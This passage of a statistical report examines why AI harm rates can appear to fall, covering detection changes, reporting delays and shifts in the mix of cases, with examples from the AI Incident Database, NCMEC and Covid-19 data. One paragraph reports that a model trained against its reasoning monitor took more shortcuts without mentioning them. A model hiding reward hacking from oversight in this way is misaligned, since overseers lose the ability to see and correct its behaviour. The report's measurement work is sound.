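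Familiarity lowers incident counts, because novelty is one of the features that Mengesha and colleagues say get a harm into the databases. The hundredth chatbot to invent a legal citation is therefore less likely to appear than the first. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID entries, the share of reported incidents attributed to AI that lacked capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since journalists may have tired of ordinary mistakes, but AI systems also became more capable in those years. The share would have fallen even without either change, because reports about AI-generated video, voices and images grew to around half of the total.

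Companies know about many harms that never reach the press, but they have legal reasons not to write them down. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that lawyers for injured customers would want to obtain a company's honest account of an AI failure. McGregor, who founded the AIID, also believes that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the best way to show it. But if fear of lawsuits makes companies record fewer of the harms they know about each year, their incident counts will fall whether or not their products improve.

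### Company figures and the effort spent on detection

Companies also publish the number of accounts they ban, posts they remove and cases they report to the authorities. These figures count the harms a company found and acted on, so they rise and fall with how much it spends on detection.

A change in reporting can greatly increase the number of recorded cases. In 2023 online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. A 2024 law made reporting compulsory, and in 2025 platforms sent 105,877, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and believes the new figure is closer to the real scale of the crime. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, reports of violent online groups that push children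 to harm themselves also more than doubled in a year, largely because companies improved their reporting.

AI companies' reports have risen steeply too. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost, which cites Wired. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024 and 300 million in January 2025, so growth in use explains only a small part of the increase. The rest could come from more abuse per user, new features or better detection, and we can't tell which from the number of reports.

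The 2025 rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC is easier to check. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had scanned its AI training data for copies of known abuse images and reported the matches with the "Generative AI" box ticked. According to Amazon, none of the reported material was AI-generated. The company had also set its scan to be over-inclusive, which produced many false matches.

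Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. The company accounts for about three quarters of the 1.43 million increase, whether NCMEC counted all or none of those reports as AI-related. That part of the increase reflects how much Amazon scanned and reported, not how often people used AI to abuse children.

The remaining quarter of reports is harder to attribute to a change in detection. Without Amazon, reports still grew to between five and eleven times their 2024 level. The range is wide because NCMEC's rounded totals leave about 400,000 reports while its published categories add up to about 330,000, and because nobody has said how many of Amazon's 2024 reports had the AI box ticked. About 133,000 of the remaining reports contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI, but more than 180,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated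 abuse images. IWF, a British hotline that searches for such material, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The hotline may also have searched harder, but its evidence doesn't depend on Amazon's scans.

A future fall in NCMEC's figure could be as misleading as the rise. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a total that makes sense only if it excludes Amazon's reports. Someone who compared the official 1.5 million with a 2026 total that also excluded them would see a fall of 73% even if nothing else had changed. Amazon could produce nearly the same fall by sending only matches that a person had checked.

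Developers can also weaken detection by accident when they train a system against the signal their monitors read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

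### When stable biases cancel and when they don't

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out between two periods. This requires the detection probability to stay constant, because only then does it cancel when an analyst divides one year's rate by the other's. Using the same procedure each year does not guarantee a constant detection probability.

Suppose volunteers follow the same rules every year but can enter only 400 incidents a year. In the first year, people use AI 10 million times and suffer 1,000 harms, so the database shows 40 incidents per million uses. In a later year, use has grown to 50 million and harms to 5,000, but the volunteers still enter 400. The recorded rate drops 80%, to 8 per million, although each use is as dangerous as before. The AIID doesn't have a fixed limit like this, since it grew from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,460 a little over a year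 later. But the same error occurs to a lesser degree whenever AI use grows faster than the capacity to record harm.

False alarms don't cancel out of the percentage change either, even when their rate is constant, because they add to the published rate instead of multiplying it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations per million every year, while the genuine harms it detects fall from 20 per million to 10. The published rate falls from 30 to 20, a drop of one third, which understates the halving of genuine harms.

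The argument also fails when groups report at different rates and their shares of use change. Suppose adults and teenagers face the same risk, but adults report half of their harms and teenagers report a tenth. If teenagers grow from 20% of users to 50%, average detection drops from 42% to 30%. The observed rate then falls by 29% with no change in risk or in anyone's willingness to report.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reason about groups whose exact reporting rates are unknown. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of complaints, it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Its members may suffer more harm, complain more readily or both.

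To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. The group's overrepresentation equals its relative risk of harm multiplied by its relative report-to-incidence ratio. If an analyst assumes that the group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, then its risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the reports that researchers had originally used to find them.

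The 1.25 is an assumption that nobody can confirm from the reports alone. The method can also miss groups that rarely complain. If a group has twice the average risk but half the average reporting rate, it sends exactly its expected share of reports and doesn't stand out. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues like the AIID because their method needs individual reports about a particular system whose users are known. A bank or a chatbot company could apply the method to its own complaints.

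### Testing a falling rate

The same reasoning works over time, leaving aside harms that are late to appear. The ratio of two years' observed rates equals the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their detection probabilities. **Worse detection can explain an entire fall only if detection dropped by the same factor as the observed rate.** If the observed rate is 0.2 times its old level, detection must have dropped to a fifth of what it was to explain the whole fall. If detection only halved, the true rate is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4 times its old level, which is still a large improvement. If detection dropped to a tenth, the true rate doubled.

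Whether detection could plausibly have dropped to a fifth of its earlier level depends partly on where it started. A company that used to catch 50% of harms and now catches 10% has probably closed a monitoring team or switched off a classifier, which someone should be able to confirm. A news database that went from catching 5% to 1% may have lost only a few contributors and some press interest. An analyst should look for a specific event that could have caused a drop that large. If there was none, at least some of the fall in the harm rate is probably real.

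The easiest check is to track an outcome that is hard to miss. Police learn of nearly every fatal crash but not every minor one, so researchers comparing driverless cars with human drivers correct for unreported human crashes. If minor harms fall by 80% and deaths per use barely change, weaker detection of minor harms is a likely explanation, although the company may instead have fixed only minor faults. This check is weaker for chatbots. Officials record almost every suicide, but no one learns of a chatbot's role unless someone reads the conversations.

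Comparing independent sources can directly reveal a change in detection. If an incident database contained 40% of an insurer's known cases last year and 20% this year, its detection of that kind of case has halved. NCMEC's data allow a rough comparison. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files labelled just over 11,000. If the companies labelled as thoroughly as NCMEC's staff, their count would rise about fourteenfold with no increase in the files themselves.

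A company can also plant known cases. Each year it might insert 200 harmful conversations into the stream that its monitors check, without telling the staff who review the alerts. If the monitors caught 160 last year and 120 this year, detection fell from 80% to 60%, which is three quarters of its old level. If the published harm rate halved over the same period, the real rate would have fallen by only about a third, since 0.5 / 0.75 is 0.67. The planted conversations must resemble real ones, including kinds that the monitors often miss. Testing the AIID this way would mean planting false news stories, so researchers could instead take a list of AI-related lawsuits from court records and count how many the database contains each year.

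In this invented example, a company has the same number of conversations in each of two years but replaced its detector between the first year and the second. If the old logs survive, the company can run the same detector on both years' conversations.

| | Harms flagged in year 1 logs | Harms flagged in year 2 logs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| New detector | 500 | 450 | −10% |
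| **Published figures (old, then new)** | 1,000 | 450 | −55% |

Both detectors show a fall of 10%, so most of the published fall came from replacing the detector. The two detectors will not always agree. If users adopt new slang for self-harm, a detector trained on older conversations will miss more of the recent harm and show too large a fall, while one trained on recent conversations may miss older expressions and show too small a fall. Reviewers would then need to read samples from both years to see which detector is more accurate. Even a perfect detector can find only harm that appears in the logs, so it will miss harm that occurs when a user follows dangerous advice after closing the chat.

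## Allowing for harms that are reported late

Late reports can distort a rate even when detection is steady. In an epidemic, deaths lag behind cases, so the crude case fatality rate is too low while the number of cases is growing.

Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients, each exactly two weeks after diagnosis. Doctors diagnose 100 patients in the first week, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three weeks. At the end of the fourth week there are 1,500 cases, but only the 300 patients diagnosed in the first two weeks have reached the two-week point. Of those, 30 have died, so the crude case fatality rate (CFR) is 2%.

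The correction is to divide the crude ratio by the fraction of cases whose outcome should be known by now. Here that fraction is 300 / 1,500, or 20%, and 2% / 0.2 gives the true 10%. Real delays vary, so each day's cases count only in proportion to the share of eventual deaths that would have happened by now:

**fraction known = sum over past days of (cases on that day × share of eventual deaths that occur within the time since) / all cases**

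*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) traces this estimator to work on the 2009 flu pandemic. It is unreliable early in an outbreak, when the fraction of outcomes known is small and dividing by it magnifies every error. Kobayashi and colleagues compare a crude CFR of 2.5% for Hubei in February 2020 with a corrected estimate of 18% (95% confidence interval 11% to 81%).

### Two corrections for Covid-19

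Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, first had to estimate the delay from first symptoms to death. They had usable dates for only 24 deaths in mainland China, and quick deaths were overrepresented among these because most patients had fallen ill recently. After allowing for this and adding later national totals, they estimated an average delay of 17.8 days.

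The delay correction raised their CFR for China from 2.29% to 3.67%. The delay's effect was larger than the difference between those figures, because the first counts only laboratory-confirmed cases and the second also includes patients whom doctors diagnosed without a test. By 3 March the crude ratio had also reached 3.67% (2,946 deaths among 80,304 cases), but this is not an independent check, since the team had fitted their model partly to those totals. Adjusting for age and undetected mild cases then lowered the estimate to 1.38%, so correcting for delay alone would have made the disease look far deadlier than they believed it was.

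Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) used a simpler method in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*. Hospital data gave a typical delay of 13 days between the confirmation of pneumonia and death, so they compared deaths up to 5 March with cases up to 21 February. They assumed that only half of the deaths between those dates were among the earlier cases. In 82 countries and territories outside China, cases grew from 354 to 2,285 in those 13 days, and the correction raised the CFR from 1.18% to 4.24%.

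In China, where the epidemic had almost stopped growing, the same method lowered the CFR from 3.74% to 3.48%, because the halving rule removed 13% of the deaths while the earlier date removed only 6% of the cases. Wilson and colleagues called the method "fairly simplistic" and expected better data to replace it. Dividing by the fraction known can never lower a ratio, because that fraction cannot exceed one.

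Both methods assume that the risk of death is constant. Goldwasser shows that when the risk changes, a corrected ratio averages past risks, so it lags behind the change. In US data on Covid deaths per hospital admission, such ratios were slow to show the higher risk at the start of the Delta wave. After the first Omicron surge, the true rate fell, but a ratio of deaths to admissions a fixed number of days earlier jumped to 50% above the true rate. Similarly, if a developer halved its true harm rate in January, late reports of last year's harms would hide some of the improvement. Filing each harm under the date it occurred avoids this but leaves the most recent period incomplete.

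### When growth alone lowers the rate

The same arithmetic applies to harms per unit of use. Suppose exposure doubles every T months, the true harm rate is r, and every harm surfaces D months after it occurs. If exposure this month is E, then exposure D months ago was E × 2^(−D/T). The harms that surface this month come from that earlier, smaller exposure, so there are r × E × 2^(−D/T) of them. Dividing by this month's exposure gives:

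**observed rate = true rate × 2^(−D/T)**

If use doubles every year, the observed rate is 71% of the true rate when harms take six months to surface and 25% when they take two years. Epidemics grow much faster. Verity and colleagues used an early growth rate equivalent to doubling every five days. At that rate, with a delay of 17.8 days, the formula gives a crude CFR that is 8% of the true one. Allowing for the spread of delays they estimated raises this to about 13%, because some patients die much sooner than average.

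If use grows at a steady rate and harms always surface after the same delay, the published rate is too low by a constant factor. Like a constant detection probability, a constant factor cannot produce a fall in the rate. For example, if a company's use has doubled every year and its harms have always taken six months to surface, it will publish 71% of the true rate every year.

Faster growth in use can make the harm rate appear to fall when it hasn't. If the doubling time shortens from twelve months to six while the reporting delay stays at six months, the observed rate drops from 71% of the true rate to 50%, an apparent improvement of 29%. The delay can also lengthen, for example because victims now wait for a court case before they speak publicly. If it goes from six months to twelve while use still doubles yearly, the observed rate also falls by 29%. Slower growth or faster reporting raises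 the observed rate and can hide a real improvement.

### Comparing years at the same age

A false fall also appears when an analyst compares a recent period, for which reports are still arriving, with an older one that is nearly complete. This can happen even when growth and reporting delay do not change. A reporting table, which epidemiologists call a reporting triangle, reveals the problem by showing when each harm occurred and when it became known. The figures here are invented.

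| Year in which the harm occurred | Exposure (million uses) | Known by end of 2024 | Known by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 2025 | 120 | – | 140 |

The rate of harms reported by the end of the year in which they occurred rose 17%, from 1.00 per million uses in 2024 to 1.17 in 2025. Someone who downloads the data at the end of 2025 sees only the last column, which shows a fall of 27%, from 1.60 to 1.17, because the 2024 harms have had an extra year to be reported.

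The table can also be used to project the final counts. The harms of 2024 grew from 100 to 160 in their second year, a completion factor of 1.6. Applying that factor to 2025 gives 140 × 1.6, or 224 harms, and a rate of 1.87 per million, again 17% higher than for 2024. Older years give the factors for later growth. If the harms of 2023 grew from 128 to 144 during 2025, the next factor is 1.125, and the projected totals become 180 for 2024 and 252 for 2025. Insurers use this procedure, called the chain-ladder method, for late claims. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) extends it to severe respiratory illness in Brazil, where delays differ between regions.

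A projection is reliable only if this year's reports arrive as quickly as last year's did. At the end of 2024, the table held 62.5% of the 2024 harms that it would hold a year later. If a new law speeds up reporting so that the 140 harms recorded for 2025 are already 80% of the total the table will hold a year later, that total is 175 and the rate has fallen by 9%. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) deals with changing delays by fitting its model only to recent data, using a window equal to the longest delay it allows for. That works for a disease whose reports arrive within days or weeks, but a harm that takes two years to be reported needs a two-year window, in which reporting habits may change several times.

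Very recent counts are hard to project even when the delays are stable. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) follows data breaches that occurred in January 2022. By the end of that month 5 were known, 18 more were reported in February, and the total had reached 91 by December. The completion factor after one month is therefore about 18, so one extra early report would add about 18 breaches to the projected total. After two months the factor is about 4.

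A completion factor also accounts only for harms that will eventually be recorded. If half of all harms never reach the database, even a perfect projection will leave out that half.

### How late AI incidents arrive

Richards and colleagues list the AIID's main fields, which include the date of each incident and the dates each report was published and submitted. An analyst can use these dates to build a reporting table, counting how many of a year's incidents had a report by the end of that year and how many had one a year later.

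Many incidents are added to the AI Incident Database late. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists the 58 incidents added in December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 28 are dated before December 2024, including seven from before 2024. The oldest, dated 2017, concerns software that allegedly helped Canadian landlords coordinate rents. Additions in early 2024 included a fatal Tesla crash from May 2022 and a false promise of a discount made by Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 (AI Incident Database, 2024).

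These additions change the totals for past years. In January 2024 the VPN company Surfshark downloaded the AIID's data and counted 121 incidents for 2023. Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) gives quarterly counts of 54, 33, 14 and 22 (which add up to 123) and suggests that "companies are starting to implement measures to prevent such incidents". Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gave 233 incidents for 2024 and called this a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149.

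The late additions don't fully explain the drop Surfshark noticed. Even if all 28 extra incidents belonged to the second half of 2023, that half would have 64 incidents against 87 in the first. More may have been added since, and press attention may also have faded after the excitement over ChatGPT early in the year. But Surfshark had no good reason to credit the companies for the drop, since it compared a quarter that had ended two weeks earlier with one for which reports had been coming in for nine months.

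The rise of 56.4% also compares counts of different ages, a new one for 2024 and a year-old one for 2023. Comparing counts made soon after each year ended gives a rise from 121 to 233, or 93%. That figure is probably too high, because the AIID's editors had become faster. Atherton reports that they had worked through much of their initial backlog by around November 2024, so the first count for 2024 was probably more complete than the first count for 2023. Applying the 2023 completion factor of 149 / 121 to 2024 would therefore give too high a count.

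Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, "up from 233 in 2024". The 233 comes from the previous year's edition, so late reports had closer to the same amount of time to arrive for both years. The report states in a footnote that past totals keep changing, as does Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the counts.

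In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured reporting delays and tried to correct for them. For 75 incidents involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, reports came an average of 170 days after the event. The curve they fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports pull up the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the average was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months.

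They then scaled up the most recent months, multiplying the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by as much as five, to avoid an artificial drop at the end of the series. That limit looks too high. If half of all incidents are reported within a day, roughly half or more of a month's incidents should be known when the month ends, so a factor of about two should be enough. However, if their report dates are the dates of news articles, the correction leaves out the time before someone submits an article and an editor accepts it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) found that most full reports in the editors' queue were one to two weeks old.

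The choice of date changed the direction of the trend in the vehicle incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number rose by 44% every 37 months when they dated incidents by when they happened, but fell when they dated them by when they were reported.

The AIID's larger weakness is that it misses most driverless-car collisions, which adjusting for delay cannot correct. Abraham and colleagues compared its monthly counts with the collisions that companies testing driverless cars must report to California within ten days. The correlation was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most, which is not statistically significant.

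### Harms that surface too late or too irregularly

The delay correction works best when most reports arrive quickly and at a steady pace. California's compulsory collision reports do, and reports of public celebrity deepfakes nearly do. The same harm can also reach one record much later than another. Air Canada's customer could complain as soon as the airline refused the discount, so a rate based on complaints to the airline would need little correction. A rate based on the AIID would have omitted the case for more than a year.

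Discrimination in lending, hiring or housing usually surfaces too late for completion factors to correct the count. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software played a part, and the pattern may emerge only after an audit or a lawsuit. Completion factors have to be calculated from older years for which all the reports have arrived. If a harm takes five years to surface and the product has existed for two, it has no such years. Using an older product's reporting delays would mean assuming that people discover both products' faults equally fast.

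Private sexual deepfakes can also surface late, even though deepfakes as a group appear to surface within days. Atherton lists an entry about images of an Australian teacher and 25 other people that a former friend made and circulated. The entry is dated July 2020 but entered the database four and a half years later. Abraham and colleagues exclude delays of more than five years as invalid, which would remove the slowest of these cases and make the typical delay look shorter.

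Harms that surface through lawsuits pose a different problem because their timing depends on the courts. One successful case can prompt many people to sue over events from several earlier years, and shortening the time limit for suing can cut off claims. The recorded dates may also be wrong. Reuel lists the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot under 23 October 2024, when the press covered his mother's lawsuit, but he had died in February. A table built on such dates would show no delay between harm and report, and it would count a death in late 2023 under 2024 if the lawsuit came that year.

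Gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, often have no date of occurrence, so there is no delay to measure.

An analyst who does not know the reporting delay can still apply the earlier test for weaker detection. In the invented table the rate appears to fall by 27%, so the fall is real only if the record for 2025 is more than 73% as complete as the record for 2024. Analysts can check this against earlier years for compulsory crash reports but not for discrimination in hiring, where a careful publisher would leave the latest years out of the trend.

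## Separating a change in risk from a change in the mix of cases

A harm rate can halve while every group of users becomes less safe, even if the company learns of every harm immediately. Suppose people use a chatbot for ordinary chats and for high-risk ones, such as conversations about suicide. The rates in this invented example are harms per 10,000 chats.

| | Share in year 1 | Rate in year 1 | Share in year 2 | Rate in year 2 |
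|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 90% | 1 | 97% | 1.2 |
| High-risk chats | 10% | 50 | 3% | 60 |
| **All chats** | 100% | 5.9 | 100% | 2.96 |

The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of use. In year 1 it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 harms per 10,000 chats, and in year 2 it is 0.97 × 1.2 + 0.03 × 60, or 2.96. Each group's rate rose by 20%, but the overall rate fell by about half because high-risk chats shrank from 10% of use to 3%. If the chatbot also grew from 10 million chats a year to 100 million, the number of harms rose from 5,900 to 29,640, and the number of high-risk chats tripled from 1 million to 3 million.

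Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend appears in every group but reverses in the total. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects about fifty years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal is impossible in some cases, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. If even the most dangerous chats in year 2 were safer than the safest chats in year 1, no change in mix could hide the improvement. The chatbot's rates run from 1 to 50 in the first year and from 1.2 to 60 in the second, which is enough overlap for the mix to push the overall rate in either direction.

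### Why Covid-19 looked deadlier in Italy than in China

By 9 March 2020, 4.4% of Italy's confirmed Covid-19 patients had died, compared with 2.3% in a large Chinese study from February. But von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, pointed out that the case fatality rate was lower in Italy than in China in every age group except children under ten, among whom neither country had recorded a death.

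| Age | China: share of cases | China: CFR | Italy: share of cases | Italy: CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10–19 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 30–39 | 17.0% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 40–49 | 19.2% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 50–59 | 22.4% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 0.2% |
| 60–69 | 19.2% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| 70–79 | 8.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 6.4% |
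| 80 and over | 3.2% | 14.8% | 19.1% | 13.2% |
| **All ages** | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.4% |

People aged 70 or over made up 41% of cases in Italy and 12% in China, and they were by far the most likely to die. The Italian data include only four deaths among people under 60, so the gaps at those ages are uncertain, but the older groups show the same pattern.

Italy's population is older than China's, with a median age of 45.4 against 38.4, but that doesn't fully explain why its COVID-19 patients were older. *Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods* (Dudel, Riffe and colleagues, 2020) reports that people aged 80 or over were 7% of the population in Italy and 6.5% in Germany, but made up 25% of recorded infections in Italy and only 11% in Germany. The mix of cases therefore also depends on who catches the virus first and who gets tested.

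Von Kügelgen and colleagues separate the influence of age from everything else with two hypothetical calculations. If China's patients had kept their ages but died at Italy's rates for each age group, China's CFR would have been 1.5% instead of 2.3%, so the direct effect of switching from China to Italy is −0.8 percentage points. If China had kept its own death rates for each age group but had Italy's mix of ages, its CFR would have been 5.6%, so the age-mediated effect is +3.3 points.

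The two effects add up to 2.5 points, but the difference between the countries was 2.2. The remaining −0.3 comes from an interaction between country and age. Italy's advantage was larger among older patients, and Italy had more of them, so the advantage had a larger effect there than it would have had in China.

The direct effect includes every difference except age, so it does not measure how good Italian hospitals were. Reporting delay probably explains some of it. Italy's confirmed cases grew by 66% in the three days after 9 March, so many of the patients counted on that date had only just fallen ill. Testing also matters. The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* does better on the direct effect than most countries in the study, which von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute to the extensive testing on board.

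The direct effect changed sign within days. Applying Italy's death rates to China's mix of ages changes China's CFR by −0.2 percentage points on 12 March, +1.2 on 19 March and +3.8 by 26 May. The age-mediated effect stayed between 3 and 3.5 points. The reversal came as reports described hospitals in northern Italy as close to collapse, but von Kügelgen and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. Dudel and colleagues also suspect the pressure on hospitals, but they point out that a CFR rises anyway when an epidemic slows, because deaths lag behind cases.

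Splitting the change by age can show that two similar trends have different causes. Dudel and colleagues found that Italy's case fatality rate rose from 4.3% on 9 March to 14.0% on 30 June, and that higher death rates within age groups accounted for almost 99% of the rise. Germany's rate rose from 1.8% on 21 March to 4.6% on 30 June, but almost 99% of that rise came from a shift toward older patients. Someone who saw only the overall rates might have looked for a failure in German hospitals, though these data give little reason to suspect one.

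Complete reversals seem to be rare, occurring in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Partial cancellation is much more common. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared 11 countries and the *Diamond Princess* with one another in both directions, and the direct and age-mediated effects had opposite signs in 64 of the 132 comparisons. An AI harm rate is therefore more likely to exaggerate or understate a change in risk than to reverse it. Even if a halving of the rate is partly real, it still needs to be corrected for the mix of cases.

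### Holding the mix fixed

The standard remedy dates from an argument about English death statistics. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing districts by the average age at which their residents died. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied a few weeks later that a district with many young people will have many young deaths however healthy it is. He recalculated each district's figure as if its population had the same ages as London's. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, identify this as direct standardisation and give the modern formula, which in this report's terms is:

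**standardised rate = sum over strata of (reference share × rate in the stratum)**

Applying the year 2 harm rates to the chatbot's year 1 mix gives a standardised rate of 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 60, or 7.08 harms per 10,000 chats. The year 1 rate on the same mix is 5.9, so the risk rose by 20%. Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers adjust for location to remove the same kind of difference in mix.

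Green, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *The confounded crude case-fatality rates (CFR) for COVID-19*, standardised the CFRs of seven countries by age, using all their cases combined as the reference. Before the adjustment, the highest CFR (Italy's 14.2%) was 17 times the lowest (Israel's 0.82%). Afterwards, the highest (Italy's 10.8%) was 2.6 times the lowest (China's 4.2%). Most of the apparent difference in deadliness between countries came from differences in their patients' ages.

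Direct standardisation requires a harm rate for every group. A company might publish the number of chats in each group but only a total for harms. An outsider who knows the earlier group rates can then use indirect standardisation, which compares the actual number of harms with the number those earlier rates would predict:

**standardised ratio = actual harms / sum over strata of (current exposure × earlier rate)**

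At year 1 rates, the chatbot's 97 million ordinary chats in year 2 would have produced 9,700 harms and its 3 million high-risk chats 15,000, for a total of 24,700. The actual number was 29,640, or 1.2 times as many. An outsider could calculate this without knowing which year 2 harms came from which kind of chat.

Both methods correct only for the groups that the analyst includes. Keiding and Clayton describe a calculation that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors he studied died. The expected number, based on national death rates for men of their ages, was 301, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for towns and countryside raised the expected number to 392, which suggested that doctors were healthier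 than their neighbours.

### Splitting the change into two parts

Standardisation shows how much the risk changed but not how much the mix contributed to the published trend. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way to split the difference between two overall rates into exactly two parts:

**risk part = sum over strata of (change in rate × average of the two shares)**

**mix part = sum over strata of (change in share × average of the two rates)**

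For the chatbot, the rate rose by 0.2 in ordinary chats, whose average share was 93.5%, and by 10 in high-risk chats, whose average share was 6.5%. The risk part is 0.2 × 0.935 + 10 × 0.065, or +0.84. Ordinary chats, whose average rate was 1.1, gained 7 percentage points of share, and high-risk chats, whose average rate was 55, lost 7 points. The mix part is 0.07 × 1.1 − 0.07 × 55, or −3.77. Together, the two parts lower the overall rate by 2.94, from 5.9 to 2.96.

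*Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out that the risk part of the Kitagawa decomposition equals the difference between two standardised rates when the reference mix is the average of the two mixes. With that average, 93.5% ordinary and 6.5% high-risk chats, the chatbot's standardised rate rises from 4.19 to 5.02. The increase is again 0.84 when calculated from the unrounded rates.

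On the year 1 mix, however, the increase was 1.18 (from 5.9 to 7.08). The two answers differ because of the same kind of interaction as in the comparison of Italy with China. High-risk chats became more dangerous while their share fell, and part of the change comes from both happening together. A three-part version of the method reports the interaction separately:

| | Risk | Mix | Interaction | Total |
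|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, starting from year 1 | +1.18 | −3.43 | −0.69 | −2.94 |
| Kitagawa's two parts | +0.84 | −3.77 | – | −2.94 |

Kitagawa's formula assigns half the interaction to each part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the three-part version for its main results and gives the two-part version as an alternative. The two-part version is easier to explain but can hide a large interaction. By 26 May 2020, Italy's CFR was 11.4 percentage points above China's. The direct effect was 3.8 points and the age-mediated effect was 3.4. The remaining 4.2 points arose because Italy had both more old patients and much higher death rates among them. Assigning half of those 4.2 points to age is a convention that no data could confirm.

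An analyst who uses ratios doesn't have to make this choice when risk changes by the same factor in every group. The chatbot's overall rate in year 2 is 0.50 times its year 1 rate, which is 1.2 (the change in risk) multiplied by 0.42 (the change in mix). Both factors are the same whichever year's mix the analyst uses. In a company's trend report, "risk raised the rate by 20% and mix lowered it by 58%" is also easier to understand than +0.84 and −3.77 harms per 10,000 chats.

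Splitting the total number of harms is harder because the volume of use changes too. The chatbot's harms rose by 23,740. If an analyst changes the volume first, then the mix and then the risk, higher risk accounts for 4,940 of them. If the risk changes first, when there are still only 10 million chats, it accounts for 1,180. Cheng, Tan and colleagues (2019) found in *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* that two widely used methods for this kind of problem are sensitive to the choice of reference group. In practical terms, 4,940 is the number of harms the company would have avoided in year 2 if its chatbot had stayed as safe as it was in year 1.

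### The choice of reference mix

If every group's risk changes by the same percentage, the standardised rate also changes by that percentage, whichever reference mix of cases is used. But the choice of reference mix can determine whether the system appears to have improved when some groups become safer and others more dangerous.

In the data from Green and colleagues, the comparison between Israel and China depends on which age mix is used. Israel had lower CFRs than China among patients under 80 but a higher one among those over 80 (21.0% against 14.8%). On the combined mix of all seven countries, Israel's standardised CFR is 4.5% and China's is 4.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On China's own, younger mix, Israel's is 1.5% and China's is 2.3%. Italy and Spain supplied 58% of the cases in the combined mix, so it gives a lot of weight to patients over 80, the only age group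 in which Israel's CFR was higher.

Suppose a different update to the chatbot makes high-risk chats safer, cutting their rate from 50 to 40, but makes ordinary chats worse, raising theirs from 1 to 1.5. The effect of the update depends on the share of high-risk chats:

| Reference mix | High-risk share | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
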